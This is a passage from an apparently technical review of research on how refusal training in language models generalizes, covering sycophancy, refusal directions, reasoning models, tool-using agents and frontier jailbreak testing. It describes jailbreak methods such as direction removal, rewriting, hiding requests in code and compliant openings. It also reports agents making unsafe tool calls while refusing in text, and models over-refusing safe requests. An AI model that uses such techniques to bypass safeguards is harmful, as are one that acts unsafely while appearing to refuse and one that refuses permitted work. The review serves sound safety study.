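where w is the pressure to fit the data and ρ is the resistance to change. If w and ρ are equal, adding 4 units leaves the weights with 2 units less of the feature than ordinary fine-tuning would. A negative β should increase sycophancy, and at modest strengths it did.

The researchers removed the addition and tested each model for sycophancy on 400 prompts and for refusal on 296 plainly harmful requests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the smallest model's sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points, but its refusal rate also fell by 7.1 points. In the largest model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusal rose by only 1.7. The middle model became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less. Adding random features instead could match or exceed the gains in refusal, and models that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not consistently refuse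 less. For direct requests, then, the tests gave no clear evidence that reducing sycophancy increases refusal.

Results differed when Wang and colleagues added a short passage of social pressure to the same harmful requests. The table shows the change in refusal rate under pressure, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary sycophancy training, compared with base model | Training with the feature added, compared with ordinary sycophancy training |
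|---|---|---|
| 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| 35B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

Sycophancy training weakened refusal under pressure in all three models, and adding the feature recovered more than half of the loss or all of it. Competing objectives might predict this contrast between pressure passages and direct requests. The pressure passages add a separate demand that a refusal would violate. A direct request has no such demand, so a less accommodating model has little extra to resist.

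The experiment is not enough to support that reading. The recovered models used stronger additions than most of those in the direct test, and Wang and colleagues call the revised training recipes exploratory. Each pressure passage also combined an emotional appeal with an explicit instruction to answer, so it is unclear which the models had become better at resisting. The researchers did not measure whether the models recognized the harm, and persuasive wording can weaken the harm signal, so the pressure may have caused a recognition failure instead of a conflict between following instructions and refusing. Sycophancy is also only a rough proxy for instruction following, because a model can follow a format instruction exactly without flattering the user.

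### Weaker evidence than for mismatched generalization

The internal evidence that instruction following competes with refusal is weaker than the evidence for mismatched generalization. In the language studies, strengthening a weak harm signal restored many refusals across several models and many languages. No comparable experiment shows an instruction-following signal overriding an intact refusal signal.

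The rewriting attack in *HARC* is the best candidate for a true override, because Llama 3.1 8B complied even though its refusal signal was active. But that attack contains no obvious competing instruction. The strongest evidence that following instructions competes with refusing is still the behavioral finding that changing one sentence of a prompt can make a refusal disappear.

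## Which features of refusal training make it generalize narrowly?

Measurements on a finished model can show where refusal fails, but not what in training caused the failure. Three features of refusal training are plausible causes. The data may contain few kinds of request, the refusals may nearly all use the same wording, or training may only weakly connect recognizing harm with refusing. They are hard to tell apart because one dataset can have all three, for example if it pairs plain English requests with variations on "I can't help with that". To separate them, researchers have to change one feature, keep the others fixed, and check what changes inside the model and which new inputs it refuses.

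*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) was an early study of safety training. It used synthetic data from a formal grammar to imitate instruction tuning, safety fine-tuning and jailbreaks, so the researchers could control what the model saw at each stage. They examined how the activations of safe and unsafe inputs cluster, which parameter changes drive the clustering, and how jailbreaks evade the resulting safety mechanism. Real requests vary in many more ways than synthetic ones, and later studies have tested changes to the training of real chat models.

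### Few kinds of request

If refusal fails because the training data lack a certain kind of request, adding requests of that kind should help. The choose-and-explain examples and recovery training both fit this prediction.

More examples of a familiar kind don't have the same effect. *HARC* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmful requests paired with refusals and on ordinary harmless conversations. A judge model rated replies to several attacks from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and the paper rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. It calls this average an attack success rate, but 0.35 does not mean that 35% of the attacks succeeded. The training greatly reduced the ratings for rewritten requests, but the rating for requests hidden in code rose from 0.350 to 0.455 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.505 in Qwen.

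The same training made both models refuse more harmless requests, so refusal training can extend to harmless requests while still failing to cover some harmful ones. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous, refusals rose from 10.9% to 23.9% in Llama and from 9.1% to 33.9% in Qwen.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found similar overreach after fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on only 100 refusals and 100 harmless answers. Their accuracy figures imply that refusals rose from 74 to 97 on 100 harmful prompts, and from 4 to 38 on 100 harmless ones. They also estimated how each training example changes the links between the model's internal features and refusal. A refused request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the expected link to violent scenes, but also the link to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups.

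These estimates are only suggestive because they come from a simple statistical model that predicted refusals of harmful prompts with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed training examples that seemed to affect the wrong features, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 38 to 28, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 97 to 96. But they did not compare this with removing examples at random, so the improvement could have come from the training set being smaller or differently balanced.

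None of these experiments varied the number of kinds of request in the training data while keeping the total number of examples fixed. There is good evidence that leaving out kinds of request matters, but it comes mainly from adding one missing kind at a time.

### Uniform refusals

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that repetitive wording helps to explain why a single direction controls refusal. When training teaches a model to begin its reply with a token r, the gradient at the last layer's activations is

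g = −w_r + Σ p(v) × w_v

Here w_v is the vector the model uses to score token v, p(v) is the probability it currently gives v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Training pushes activations against the gradient, so it pushes them toward w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests toward the same vector, while different first words push them in different directions.

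To measure how concentrated the resulting activations are, Labunets subtracts the harmless average from each harmful request's activations and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the rows extend along a series of perpendicular directions, from most to least. The stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square:

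stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values of 5, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of (25 + 1 + 1)/25 = 1.08, so its rows lie nearly along one line. With singular values of 3, 3 and 3, the stable rank is (9 + 9 + 9)/9 = 3, so the rows extend equally in three directions. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, sets of 60 harmful requests had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

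Labunets proves that the stable rank of the refusals' first tokens is one divided by the share of the most common first token. For example, the stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common.

The main experiment changed the wording and kept the requests fixed:

1. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry prompts and paired them with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens.
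2. A separate copy of the model was then fine-tuned on each version of the data.
3. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time.

With more openings, the stable rank rose, especially in the middle and late layers. Removing a single direction also stopped fewer refusals. During training, removing it lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

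This is direct evidence that the wording of refusals can affect their geometry. However, the prompts were harmless, so the experiment did not test how a model learns to connect harm with refusal. It also started from a chat model that already had a refusal mechanism. The only attack tested was removing one direction, which requires access to the model's activations, whereas a jailbreak changes only the prompt. It is unknown whether varied refusals would help a model refuse a translated or reformatted request, and Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defense.

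The explanation of the refusal direction's origin is also less certain than the wording effect. Labunets found that a small training step toward a refusal shifts activations one way along this direction, while a step toward other text shifts them the opposite way. But Labunets measured this in the finished model, where the direction already controlled refusal, so the results cannot show that such steps created it.

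### The training method

Comparisons of training methods are weaker evidence about cause, because the data usually change along with the method. Labunets compared published OLMo 2 checkpoints from successive training stages. The pretrained model rarely refused, and removing its candidate refusal direction had hardly any effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests and had a working refusal direction. That direction barely changed during preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but removing it after those stages stopped many more refusals than removing it after supervised fine-tuning alone. The later methods may make refusal depend more on one direction, or the difference may come from the data or the additional training.

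*HARC* also found mixed results. In Llama, preference tuning gave a lower average attack rating than supervised refusal training (0.067 against 0.157), but it made the model refuse more of the safe XSTest requests (48.8% against 23.9%). In Qwen, preference tuning gave a higher attack rating and fewer refusals of safe requests. The two methods also used different training data, so neither is clearly better at making refusal generalize.

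### A weak link from harm to refusal

If models often recognize harm without refusing, training that raises both signals together should help where extra refusals do not. *HARC* adds such a term to ordinary refusal training. For each harmful request, it measures the cosine similarity a between the activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and the similarity b between the activations at a later template token and the refusal direction. The penalty is

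max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, 0.5 − b)

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the method applies a penalty if either similarity is above zero. It applies similar penalties over the first 32 tokens of the reply, where a harm signal may appear even if it was missing before. Another term keeps replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

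The table compares the original models, models trained with only the refusals and the harmless-reply term, and models trained with the full method. The first three result columns show judge ratings, where lower is safer.

| Model and training | Repeated rewriting | Persuasive rewriting | Request hidden in code | Safe XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
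| Llama 3.1 8B, without the penalties | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without the penalties | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.490 | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full method | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

The penalties reduced every attack rating in both models, and refusals of safe requests also fell. Average scores on five capability tests stayed almost the same, at 67.0% against 66.8% in Llama and 71.7% against 71.4% in Qwen.

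After training, the model's internal harm and refusal signals for persona and rewriting prompts moved close to those for plainly harmful requests, while the signals for requests hidden in code stayed close to those for harmless ones. This matches the attack results, in which rewriting attacks mostly failed but the code attack kept much of its effect.

This is the best evidence so far that strengthening these signals broadens refusal, but it does not isolate the link between them. The penalty treats the two signals separately and does not reward the model for making the refusal signal depend on the harm signal. If both are weak, training strengthens both, so some of the gain may come from better recognition of harm. A more direct test would check whether suppressing the harm signal reduces refusal more after training than before.

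The method also reduced attack ratings in larger models, but it increased over-refusal. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average rating over four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and in Qwen2.5 72B it fell from 0.523 to 0.148. Capability averages changed little, but refusals of harmless requests from CoCoNot rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen.

### Training more than one way to refuse

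Models can have several refusal directions without special training, yet removing one is often enough to stop them from refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call this fail-open behavior. They tried to make refusal fail-closed, so that a model would still refuse after losing part of the mechanism. Their method repeats three steps over ten rounds:

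1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those from earlier rounds while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while preserving its behavior on harmless requests.

They used 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests, and tested the models on six attacks. The table shows results before and after training. General accuracy is an average over six tests.

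| Model | Average attack success rate | Safe XSTest requests answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

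General accuracy barely changed, but Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B refused many more safe requests. The true increase in these refusals may be larger, because the training data included 200 other XSTest requests.

Adding any one of three directions to the trained Llama 3 model made it refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. Jailbreaks weakened the first five of the ten directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack eliminated all five. The last five were hardly active on any prompt. Removing all ten raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%, but raised it to 97% in a version of the method that removed only the newest direction in each round.

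The comparison shows that removing the directions together during training creates real redundancy. The model still refuses when all ten directions are removed, so some of its refusal must come from elsewhere. Coalson and Hong suggest a nonlinear mechanism that their search can't find.

Researchers also trained models on the models' own earlier refusals. Chat models tend to open refusals in similar ways, so training probably doesn't need varied wording to create several ways to refuse.

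It is less clear that redundancy is the reason jailbreaks fail. In Gemma 2 2B, the full method lowered the attack success rate from 54.8% to close to 1% on the same four attacks. Removing only the newest direction left the rate about five times as high as the full method did, so most of the improvement didn't require removing the directions together.

A competing method, latent adversarial training, perturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful replies and trains the model to resist. The average attack success rate was 2.1% with this method and 1.6% with the fail-closed method, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jailbreaks succeeded only 2.0% of the time on average against the Llama 3 model trained with latent adversarial training, but removing one refusal direction made that model comply with 51.5% of harmful requests. A model can evidently resist many jailbreaks while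 its refusals still depend heavily on one direction, so resistance to direction removal is a poor measure of how broadly refusal generalizes.

### Do the gains extend to unfamiliar inputs?

Both studies found gains against attacks that were not in the training data. In Coalson and Hong's tests, three of the six attacks also adapted their prompts to each trained model, which makes the attacks' low success rates more convincing. However, the researchers chose which round's model to keep by testing the models against five of the six attack types on separate requests, so these attacks influenced that choice but not the training examples.

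Coalson and Hong also tested encoded requests, but the original models already answered almost none of them. An attack that reverses the word order of a request was more informative. It succeeded 82.0% of the time on the original Gemma 2 9B and 21.5% after fail-closed training. On a recovery-trained version of the same model, it still succeeded 82.0% of the time and reduced the refusal signal by 96.4%. Restoring that signal during the reply cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. The attack therefore works by weakening the refusal signal, but the test can't show whether the model had recognized the harm.

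Redundant refusal directions did not reliably help when a reply already had a compliant opening. Averaged over the five models, the success rate of attacks using such openings fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but it was still 83.5% to 87.5% in Llama 3 8B, the model that best resisted the six prompt attacks. Making refusal harder to suppress before the reply does not necessarily teach a model to stop complying once it has started.

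Requests hidden in code remained the hardest case for *HARC*. The paper argues that its penalties can only amplify existing signals, and that these requests produce almost none. The formula doesn't support this, because cosine similarity is most sensitive to changes in direction when the two vectors are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the harmful training data included no prompts from the code attack, so training never applied the penalties to such requests. Training on some of these requests and testing on a different code format would show whether the model had learned to recognize harm in code or only to refuse one more format.

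## Do the findings hold for reasoning models, tool-using agents and frontier systems?

Most of the internal evidence on refusal comes from open chat models that reply immediately, many of which have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Arditi et al. and *HARC* included models of about 70 billion parameters, but these also reply immediately. Many current systems call tools, reason at length before replying, and run behind additional safeguards that their developers control.

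### The refusal signal during reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought between special tokens before it replies. Some of these models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Others learn by distillation, in which a smaller model imitates a stronger model's reasoning.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied ten open reasoning models, five of each kind. They trained a probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, and used it to calculate a refusal score for each token:

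refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the last-layer activation vector at that token, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers tracked the score from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

In models that often gave harmful replies, the score rose gradually, leveled off, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which behaved more safely, showed little or no cliff.

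In the probe's training data, refusal always came with harmful requests, so the score may partly measure harm. Either way, the cliff looks like a failure to trigger refusal, because a strong sign of harm or refusal is present shortly before the model complies.

To find the cause, the researchers ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the cliff. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly toward compliance. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. Without any intervention, two distilled DeepSeek models gave harmful replies to 32.0% and 31.2% of the requests in JailbreakBench.

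This is causal evidence that a few heads suppress refusal just before the reply. But Yin and colleagues warn that removing heads can harm other abilities, and removing too many can make the output collapse. An incoherent reply would also count as harmless, so some of the improvement could come from damage to the model.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on the 700 examples with the largest cliffs, out of about 40,000. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0% and 3.0%, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set. So few examples would probably not be enough to teach the models to recognize harm from scratch. But the other selection methods kept about 5,600 and 21,600 examples, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of examples mattered.

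### What "the first few tokens" means now

Shallow safety alignment is a claim about the opening of the reply. A reasoning model has two openings, the start of its reasoning and the start of its visible reply. The refusal cliff occurs at the start of the visible reply. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a drop at the start of the reasoning.

Three distilled DeepSeek reasoning models and ordinary chat models from the same families had similar refusal signals while processing a harmful request. At the first generated token, the signal stayed high in the chat models but fell in the reasoning models. On a normalized scale, the gap between the reasoning model and its chat counterpart widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, but by only 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

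When the researchers made the reasoning start with a single safety-related word, attack success fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen-based one. Adding the refusal direction at the same position had a similar effect. But the models usually began their reasoning with a word such as "Okay" even when they eventually refused, so a weak refusal signal at the first token doesn't guarantee that a model will comply.

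The two studies tested some of the same models, but their results seem to conflict. One reports a strong signal during reasoning, and the other reports an early collapse. However, they measured different things. Yin and colleagues used a probe on the last layer, while Yang, Yu and colleagues averaged over all layers and took their refusal directions from the matching chat models. A brief dip at the first token could also be hard to see on a curve covering the whole prompt and chain of thought.

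Other work asks when the outcome becomes settled. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The identity of that token predicted almost nothing. They also cut each chain of thought at several points, generated eight replies from each cut, and measured disagreement as

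4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The value is 0 if all replies agree and 1 if they split evenly. Coin flips would average 0.875, but after only 20% of the reasoning, all four models were below 0.2.

Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed outcomes, no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly continues toward an outcome set early on.

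A probe can predict outcomes across many prompts simply because some prompts are much more likely to produce a refusal than others. It is less informative about borderline prompts, where the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain varied much less than replies to the same prompt, so the reasoning affects the outcome.

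They then examined 32 prompts per model for which the chain of thought strongly affected whether the model complied. In a distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. For one request, the model almost always complied when the chain opened by treating the task as something it was working out for itself, but always refused when a similar opening described someone else asking for help. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies, but it is also larger than the Llama model, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that findings from distilled models may not transfer to models trained in other ways.

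Something close to the original claim still holds for distilled models, although the decisive opening may be a sentence of reasoning instead of the first words of the reply. "The first few tokens" is too narrow a description for models such as gpt-oss-20b.

### Refusal in activations and in text

The chain of thought also complicates the single-direction result. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing the direction also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

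In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much refusal depends on the chain of thought. They gave one distilled Llama model 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses, and pushed its activations away from refusal while keeping, deleting or regenerating its chain of thought.

| Activations | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
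| Pushed away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Regenerated during the intervention | 94% |
| Unchanged | Copied from the regenerated version | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently helps preserve the refusal, and reasoning written during the intervention can cause the model to comply after the intervention ends. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the model complied when its reasoning was removed but its activations were left unchanged.

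Reasoning doesn't always support refusal. In the models Yin and colleagues studied, cutting the reasoning short made refusals more common. Yang, Meier and colleagues chose only requests their model refused, so the original reasoning they preserved probably favored refusal.

### When refusal doesn't reach the tool call

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending a structured command to a database. If refusal training teaches a model mainly which sentences to write, it may not control which commands the model issues.

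*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Every model sometimes refused a harmful request in its final message after attempting a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check whether each call was appropriate. Because the test scored the last message after all tool calls, some of these models may have retrieved data and then declined to share it. That is still a safety failure, but it doesn't necessarily show a model refusing and acting at the same moment.

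Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked for the internal cause in five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote each request in three versions: an ordinary chat request, a request with tools available, and a more pressured request with tools. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe. Their main measure is

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) / (all requests refused in chat)

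Qwen3 14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. The table gives results for all five models. The last two columns come from separate tests on smaller sets of prompts.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence with tools | Chat refusals after removing the direction | Unsafe calls stopped by restoring the signal |
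|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 78% → 94% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 49% → 33% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 71% → 59% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 66% → 100% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 68% → 33% | 34% |

A model with low divergence can still act unsafely. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

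For each model, Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless chat requests. In every model except Llama, activation along this direction was lower with tools than in chat. Low activation predicted an unsafe tool call in all five models, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86.

They then restored the signal to its level in the matching chat request. This stopped only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It stopped 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. Stronger pushes along the direction removed nearly all unsafe calls only when they also disrupted harmless tool use or made the output incoherent. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

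Both of the 2023 explanations could apply. Safety training may include few harmful tool requests, which would be mismatched generalization. The tool versions also asked for particular tools, so following instructions may have competed with refusing. Because Gupta and colleagues changed the wording and the availability of tools together, they cannot separate the two effects. Their direction also mixes harm with refusal, so it cannot show whether the models failed to recognize the harm.

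### What this does to the single-direction claim

The increases in Qwen and Gemma are the opposite of what we would expect from Arditi and colleagues' result. Removing random directions left refusal in both models almost unchanged, so the increases aren't just a response to any disturbance. Adding the refusal direction made Qwen refuse 33% of harmless requests, but had almost no effect in Mistral or Gemma.

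The way Gupta and colleagues chose their directions may explain much of this. Arditi and colleagues selected a direction mainly for its effect on refusal, and rejected candidates whose removal changed the model's predictions on harmless requests too much. Gupta and colleagues selected the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most, which was always more than 80% of the way through the model. Refusal does not necessarily depend on a large difference in a late layer.

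The researchers also applied the earlier check, which requires an average KL divergence below 0.1 on harmless requests. Only Command R's direction passed, at 0.04. The value was 1.59 for Qwen and 11.34 for Gemma. Gemma's output broke down when they removed the original direction, and the Gemma figure in the table comes from a modified version.

These results do not refute the claim that a chat model contains some direction whose removal stops refusals. In Qwen, four of the 21 layers considered had a direction that passed the check, and one of those directions might have worked. In Mistral and Gemma, none of the layers searched had one that passed, so finding a usable direction may be harder than the earlier results suggest. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that the effect of adding refusal directions varies substantially between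 model families.

In the tool experiments, changing a direction that affects chat refusals didn't reliably control the model's actions. Such a direction therefore isn't a general measure of whether a system will behave safely.

### How robust are frontier systems?

Commercial systems have more than one safeguard. The model may refuse a request itself, and separate classifiers may block the request or the reply. Suppose a model answers 30% of disguised harmful requests, and a classifier blocks 99% of those answers. The system then gives a harmful answer to only 0.3% of these requests, although the model's own refusal is as narrow as it was without the classifier.

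According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), government testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find them rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Jailbreaks have become much harder to find only for certain models and categories, and protection still varies between companies, as the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes.

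Better defenses against one kind of harm don't show that refusal training generalizes more broadly, because the gain could come from a classifier trained on biology, from more refusal examples, or from both. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests with several leading developers, Davies credits dedicated engineering with making attacks harder, but reports that every frontier model his team tested could still be jailbroken. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

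Success rates are also hard to compare across developers. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks cause only minor misbehavior while others make a model much more dangerous, and that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

### The prediction about scale

Wei and colleagues predicted that scale alone would not remove either failure mode and might make mismatched generalization worse. The first prediction has held up well, since testers could still break every system in the government study even though models have become far more capable since 2023. Dedicated engineering did make attacks harder, which also fits their view that safety mechanisms have to keep pace with the model.

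None of this isolates the effect of scale, because newer systems also differ from older ones in training data, reasoning and external safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025) reports large safety improvements over the previous model in the same small tier, which suggests that better training can improve safety a great deal without a move to a larger class of model. Divergence also didn't rise or fall consistently with size among the five open models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but worse than the 7-billion-parameter Command R.

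There is no good evidence for the stronger prediction that scale makes mismatched generalization worse. Testing it would require comparing refusal across models of several sizes that had the same safety training, using inputs that all of them can understand.

### What closed weights prevent

Outside researchers can measure how often a commercial system refuses, but they can't read its internal harm and refusal signals or test what happens when those signals change. If a classifier blocks a translated request, they also can't tell whether the model would have refused it. Yin and colleagues note that their method may be impractical for proprietary models because it needs access to internal activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues point out that commercial developers also don't show the original chain of thought of their reasoning models.

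Developers can run such tests themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, including a case where it refused a disguised request only after it had started to answer. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight model that Anthropic has since replaced, and a few traced prompts can't show how broadly its refusal generalized. A stronger test would turn to a current model with its external classifiers switched off, and measure harm and refusal signals on the same requests in many languages, formats and tool settings.
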